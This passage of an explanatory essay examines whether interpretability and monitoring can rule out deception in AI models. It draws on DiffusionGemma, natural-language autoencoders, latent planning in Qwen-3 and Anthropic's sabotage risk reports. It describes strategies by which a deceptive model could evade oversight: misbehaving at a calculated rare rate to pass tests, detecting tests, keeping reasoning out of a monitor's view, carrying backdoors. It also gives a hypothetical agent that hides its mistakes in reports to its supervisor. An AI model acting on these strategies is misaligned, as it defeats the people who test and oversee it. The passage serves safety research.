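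DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar results on the standard monitoring tests. The team suggests this may be partly because the tests involved long answers, which DiffusionGemma writes block by block, much as an ordinary model writes token by token.

Within a block, the final text can leave out part of the reasoning. The team asked the model to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In some runs the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it. A monitor that saw only the finished text would miss a digit the calculation depended on.

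The order of the text can also mislead. When the team asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and to put the answer before the reasoning, it first wrote 9, then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. Unlike in an ordinary model, reasoning that comes after an answer can have produced it, so a monitor needs the intermediate steps to know which part of the text led to which.

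Redwood Research classifies DiffusionGemma as having high opaque depth despite these results, because its vectors don't meet the rule for readable outputs. It considers the DeepMind team's work valuable but expects this way of reading vectors to become less effective as models grow. The team warns that its conclusions depend on how this particular model works, and that heavy training on task success could make the vectors harder to read.

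### Turning activations into text

If a model does more of its reasoning inside a forward pass, one response is to translate its activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two language models. A *verbaliser* turns an activation from the residual stream into a written description, and a *reconstructor* turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the reconstruction match the original.

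This resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of a list of features. It also has an error term, because the reconstruction is not guaranteed to be exact. The researchers report that the descriptions read as plausible accounts of what the model is computing and become more informative as training continues, although training rewards only reconstruction.

The model continues to act on the original activation, so the description isn't a bottleneck. A developer could try to make the description a bottleneck by replacing the original activation with the reconstruction. Redwood Research considers an extreme version in which a model reasons over many steps. At each step, the verbaliser turns the model's final state into a long block of text, and the reconstructor turns that text into the input for the next step. Every step would pass through English sentences, so the system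 might seem to have no more opaque depth than a few forward passes.

Redwood Research doesn't count this text as readable. Training rewards the verbaliser for whatever wording lets the reconstructor recover the activation, so the words can become a code for numbers and lose their ordinary meaning. The same incentive pushes extra information into a concept bottleneck when developers train both halves together. The text has plenty of room for such a code, because 300 tokens can carry up to about 4,700 bits. If the text were long enough to reconstruct each activation almost perfectly, the system would work just like latent reasoning with an unnecessary translation step.

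Redwood Research's objection applies to text that the model reasons through, not to an autoencoder that only helps people study a model. An auditor can treat the autoencoder's descriptions as hypotheses and test them by intervention. For example, if the description of an activation mentions account 7391, the auditor can change the account number in the prompt and see whether the refund agent's decision changes.

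## From a bound on influence to a claim about deception

An auditor who changes the account number is testing one suspicion. The claim that a model has no hidden plan is much broader, because it covers plans that nobody has thought to look for. One proposal avoids the search by running only the parts of the model that people understand.

### The 99.9% argument

In 2025, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability probably can't give high confidence that a model isn't deceptive. One reason he gave was that researchers who find no deception may have missed it, and it isn't clear whether they would have to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule that out.

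A commenter responded to this point by proposing to run only the understood 99.9% of a model, leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Ideally, the reduced model would be useful enough to automate research. Researchers could also use it as a trusted overseer of the full model while they worked on explaining more of the full model.

This idea is attractive because nobody has to find the deception or even suspect it. Suppose the refund agent's component for account 7391 is in the unexplained 0.1%. Leaving out that 0.1% disables the component, even though patching and ablation missed it.

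One respondent accepted the principle but said that existing explanations recover only something like 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they describe. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between researchers, includes the similar judgement that current work fails to explain much of models' performance and is therefore far from ambitious success. The range depends on the measure, and causal scrubbing and autoencoders have sometimes scored higher, but nobody has yet come close to understanding a working model almost completely.

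Another reply questioned what "understand" means, because an autoencoder's features can carry unintended content in their exact values and may not quite match their labels. It conceded that a stricter definition might solve this.

It also raised a problem that better labels wouldn't solve. The last few percent of a model may consist of a long tail of rules of thumb, and people could understand each one without knowing what happens when many combine. Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check for customers it has verified before, treats a colleague's promise as binding, and accepts forwarded messages as a record of what colleagues said. Each rule is reasonable, but together they let a verified customer get any refund by forwarding a made-up promise. A model with 1,000 such rules has 499,500 pairs of them and about 166 million sets of three.

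However, the reply mainly questioned whether anyone could get that far, and it called the idea plausibly helpful if someone could. Nanda's essay left open that large numbers of AI researchers might change the outlook, for instance by inspecting every learned feature in detail. According to Wiblin, Nanda said in a later interview that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

### Running the replacement or the full model

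Researchers with a nearly complete explanation could either deploy the legible replacement, as the commenter proposed, or deploy the full model and cite the explanation as evidence that the opaque part does little.

| | Deploy the legible replacement | Deploy the full model |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must show about the opaque part | That none of it remains in the replacement | That its influence stays below the margin of every decision that matters |
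| What they must show about the legible part | That the labels are complete and the combinations are safe | The same |
| Inputs the evidence must cover | Those the replacement will receive | Those the full model will receive, including rare triggers in the opaque part |
| Capability lost | Whatever the opaque part contributed | None |

The replacement is currently much less capable than the original model. GPT-4 performed like a model trained with a tenth of the compute when an autoencoder's reconstructions were substituted at one layer. If training compute triples each year, a replacement that falls this far short is about two years behind. A company could accept that lag in a refund agent, but probably not in a system built for frontier research.

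The replacement is also a new model, so it needs its own behavioural tests. The opaque part might do something useful, such as check that the customer owns the account, and removing it would then make the agent less safe. However, the tests no longer have to detect anything in the parts that developers removed.

Deploying the full model keeps all its capability, but the evidence has to be much stronger. Developers would need a worst-case bound that holds for the inputs the model will actually receive, rather than just a low average effect from ablation or a high completeness score. So far, researchers have useful bounds of this kind only for very small models and for single layers of somewhat larger ones.

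The commenter's proposed overseer lies between these policies. The full model would act, the replacement would process the same input, and reviewers would check any action on which the two disagreed. Suppose the full model takes a million actions a day, and the opaque part causes one harmful action that the replacement would not have taken. Reviewers would have about 100 cases to check, including the harmful one, if the two disagree on 0.01% of ordinary actions, but about 500,000 if they disagree on half.

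This seems like the most promising use of an incomplete explanation, because it compares the models on each action instead of averaging over all actions. But the replacement models in Ameisen and colleagues' work matched the original model's next token on only about half of moderately difficult prompts. And most disagreements would occur because the full model was better at the task, so reviewers might get used to siding with it.

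### Why rare behaviour defeats averages

Suppose the opaque part changes one action in a million, and on that action the replacement's loss is 10 nats higher than the full model's. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms.) The replacement's mean loss is then higher by 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 nats.

An explanation can score very well and still fail to rule out this kind of behaviour. If the gap between the original loss and the loss of a disabled model is 10 nats, an explanation that recovers 99.9% of it leaves 0.01 nats unexplained, which is enough for 1,000 separate behaviours of this kind.

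Measuring the average more precisely is a poor way to find them. If ordinary errors in the replacement make the difference in loss vary by about 0.1 nats from one action to the next, a researcher needs roughly 400 million actions to tell a shift of 0.00001 nats from chance. Even then, the researcher wouldn't know whether the shift came from a few large changes or many tiny ones.

It takes fewer samples to look for the harmful actions directly. If such an action occurs with probability p each time, independently, the chance of seeing none in n samples is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be at most 0.05:

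n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To support a limit of one harmful action in a million samples, the tester needs about 3 million samples with no harmful actions. If one turns up, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total to support the same limit. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions, the tester needs 6 million samples in which the reviewers find none.

Even under this limit, an agent that takes 10 million actions a day could still take up to ten harmful ones daily. If the agent will take N actions over its lifetime, developers would need about 60 × N clean samples to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of even one harmful action is at most 5%.

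High coverage is still good evidence against one kind of deception. In a common account of deceptive models, the model performs well *because* it reasons, on a large share of its inputs, that good performance serves its real goal. An explanation that truly recovers 99.9% of the performance would probably have to include that reasoning. But a component that checks each request for an opportunity, and almost never finds one, contributes nothing to ordinary performance, so an explanation can omit it and still recover nearly all of the performance.

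All of these sample sizes also depend on the test inputs coming from the same source as the real ones. Three million clean conversations provide no evidence about account 7391 if that customer is in none of them. A developer can add unusual inputs to the tests, but only kinds that somebody has thought of.

A model that misbehaves strategically makes this worse, because it can choose how often to act. If it expects 3 million tests and a billion real actions, it could misbehave at random with a probability of 1 in 100 million per action. It would then have a 97% chance of passing every test and take about ten harmful actions in deployment. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an evaluation of this strategy. The testers clearly failed to draw out the model's full ability, so Anthropic put no confidence in the results.

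If a model can recognise tests, it doesn't have to rely on chance. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools showed Claude Mythos Preview suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing this in its reasoning. Clean behaviour in those transcripts is therefore weaker evidence about what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test.

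### Latent planning in Qwen-3

A hidden plan has to shape what a model does before the plan's goal appears. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested for this in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They argue that it isn't enough to decode a future word from the activations. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a simple classifier could probably predict many later tokens, but continuing the sequence takes no planning. They define *latent planning* as an internal representation of a future word or concept that has two effects:

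- *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later.
- *Backward planning:* it also causes the model to write something beforehand that makes the word or concept fit.

For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later. That would satisfy the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" next, whatever the capital was.

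In their simplest test, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to settle on the noun to choose between "a" and "an". All five models usually chose "a" when it was correct. The two smallest never chose "an", the middle ones chose it more often as size increased, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose it in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

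The researchers used transcoders to find features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which activated other features that promote the right article. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting the planned-word features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", the models' default. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held the other features fixed, so the planned word must act partly through later features.

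This is good causal evidence of a short plan, and it shows how easily a reader could overlook one. The "accountant" feature seems to represent just the word, in any context. Its label would be correct and unsurprising on a prompt about financial records, but it wouldn't show that the feature affects the choice of article. The planning features also carried only a small share of the total influence on the output. Much of the rest probably promoted both articles equally, which doesn't affect the choice between them.

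The second test involved longer plans. The researchers collected 985 first lines of rhyming couplets and had each model write the second line. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. The researchers then turned down the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and turned up those for a different one. After this change, the larger models ended the second line in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence that they plan ahead.

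To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original and altered lines, then had the model complete each one while they kept promoting the new rhyme. If the model had written the altered line to prepare for that rhyme, it should have been more likely to produce the rhyme there. The rhyme was equally likely after either line. A few features did seem to prepare short phrases (a "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night"), but these were uncommon.

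So a model of this size plans a word or two ahead and rarely plans a whole line. That is mildly reassuring about small models, but not about the much larger models now in use, because planning increased with size, and earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose "rabbit" as a rhyme and then write a line leading to it. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning, since it makes a model continue from words it generated earlier.

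The plans they found didn't share one mechanism, either. The circuit for articles differs from the one for rhymes, and they describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. Removing one planner would therefore not remove the others. For a hidden goal that no single word reveals, they propose tracing back from a direction that stands for a broader action, such as making a particular suggestion, but few researchers have tried this.

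### Whether an intention has a location

An intention to deceive might not have its own feature the way a planned rhyme can. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* separates an algorithmic level, such as circuits and features, from an intentional level of beliefs and goals. Interpretability researchers usually look for a match between the two. For example, they might delete a circuit, find that the model no longer knows some fact, and conclude that the circuit held that knowledge. The post argues that nobody understands the connection well enough to build a reliable deception detector, and that this would still be true after a lot of progress on interpretability. It suggests that looking for an internal counterpart of an intention may be a category mistake, because the intention might belong to the model as a whole, just as a company can have a policy that no single employee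 holds.

Critics of the post thought this was too strong. Researchers have found simple internal representations of some such states, including refusal, and even learning that an intention depends on one half of the network would be useful. One critic also suggested that if researchers could read a model's beliefs, they could flag every case where its writing contradicts them. They wouldn't need to recognise a scheme, because catching all deliberate lies would catch strategic deception too.

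Smith, who defended the post, doubted that this would work in general. A model may have a simple representation of the fact that Paris is in France, but that doesn't mean it has one for "this safeguard is adequate" or "this program has no security flaws". A model can also mislead people without contradicting any belief, by predicting what they want to hear and writing that, whether or not it is true. These objections seem strong against a general lie detector, but they leave room for detectors of specific, well-studied kinds of deception.

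The disagreement matters for the 99.9% argument, which assumes that any deception is in the 0.1% that developers leave out. Suppose the refund agent predicts what its supervisor will approve, prefers reports that get quick approval, and shortens its reports by dropping details. It may hide its mistakes even though no component is specifically for hiding anything. If developers understand all three tendencies, they will keep them in the replacement, which will mislead the supervisor just as the original did.

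A complete causal bottleneck would work wherever the intention is in the network, even if the intention involves the whole network. But people would still have to infer the intention from the legible variables, which is as hard as recognising a theft in the server agent's four routine steps.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* is more hopeful. It accepts that a network could in principle hide deception so well that no feasible method would find it, much as encryption hides a message, but argues that the networks training produces may be far easier to read than arbitrary programs. Engineers can check whether a bridge is stable without tracking the vibration of its crystals, and a network's high-level behaviour might likewise be largely independent of its small circuits. If deception is a high-level behaviour, and only a couple of such behaviours are active at each token,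 checking every token could take little compute.

The post presents this story as plausible but doesn't claim it is more than 50% likely. A plausible story is enough to show that detecting deception from a model's internals isn't hopeless. A safety claim about a particular model would require evidence that the separation between levels exists in that model, including on inputs designed to break that separation.

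### How much safety reports rely on internal evidence

Developers have started to publish reports arguing that particular models are safe. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, but no decision under the company's safety policy depended on it. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report. Both agreed with its risk estimate, although Anthropic notes that they doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

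The later report on Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to a bottleneck argument. It rates the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "very low but not negligible". It argues in part that the model is unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across situations, and probably couldn't hide them from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic writes that it lacks "a sufficient understanding of our models' internal states" to settle this by studying the model in isolation. It compares this limit to that of neuroscience, which can't rule out deception in humans, and combines several kinds of evidence, including the model's training, abilities and similarity to earlier models.

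Internal evidence has a supporting role in this case. The company ran a second version of most of its important tests, suppressing internal features that might lead the model to think it was being tested. It also says that limited work on the internals of recent models was reassuring. It doesn't bound what the unexplained parts of the network could do.

The report puts more weight on the limits of hidden reasoning. Anthropic has little confidence that the model's written reasoning is complete, so it claims only that the model can't do long step-by-step reasoning with information it leaves out of the text. To test this, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase and found that the model solved maths problems just as well. Filler tokens helped a little, but only with work the model could do in parallel. Anthropic considers this a fairly strong reason to expect the model to be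 worse at planning sabotage when it doesn't write the plan down.

This is a reasonable use of a partial bottleneck, because it doesn't claim that no unwritten plan exists. But developers have to make the argument again for each new model, since the ability to work without written reasoning can grow as quickly as it did in Astra.

Anthropic also tested whether the model could carry out a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main job. The model succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, and 16% when it had no written reasoning. Anthropic infers that it would very probably catch a model that kept trying this, but that inference is much weaker for a model that tries only once.

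Anthropic accepts this gap. It assumes that Opus 4.6 may have rare forms of misbehaviour that its tests didn't find, and says that narrow ones, such as a backdoor planted through the training data, would be especially hard to catch. The component for account 7391 would be one of these narrow cases. The report relies on monitoring and security to address the remaining risk, but the strength of the monitoring is uncertain. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview to say that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

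Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.
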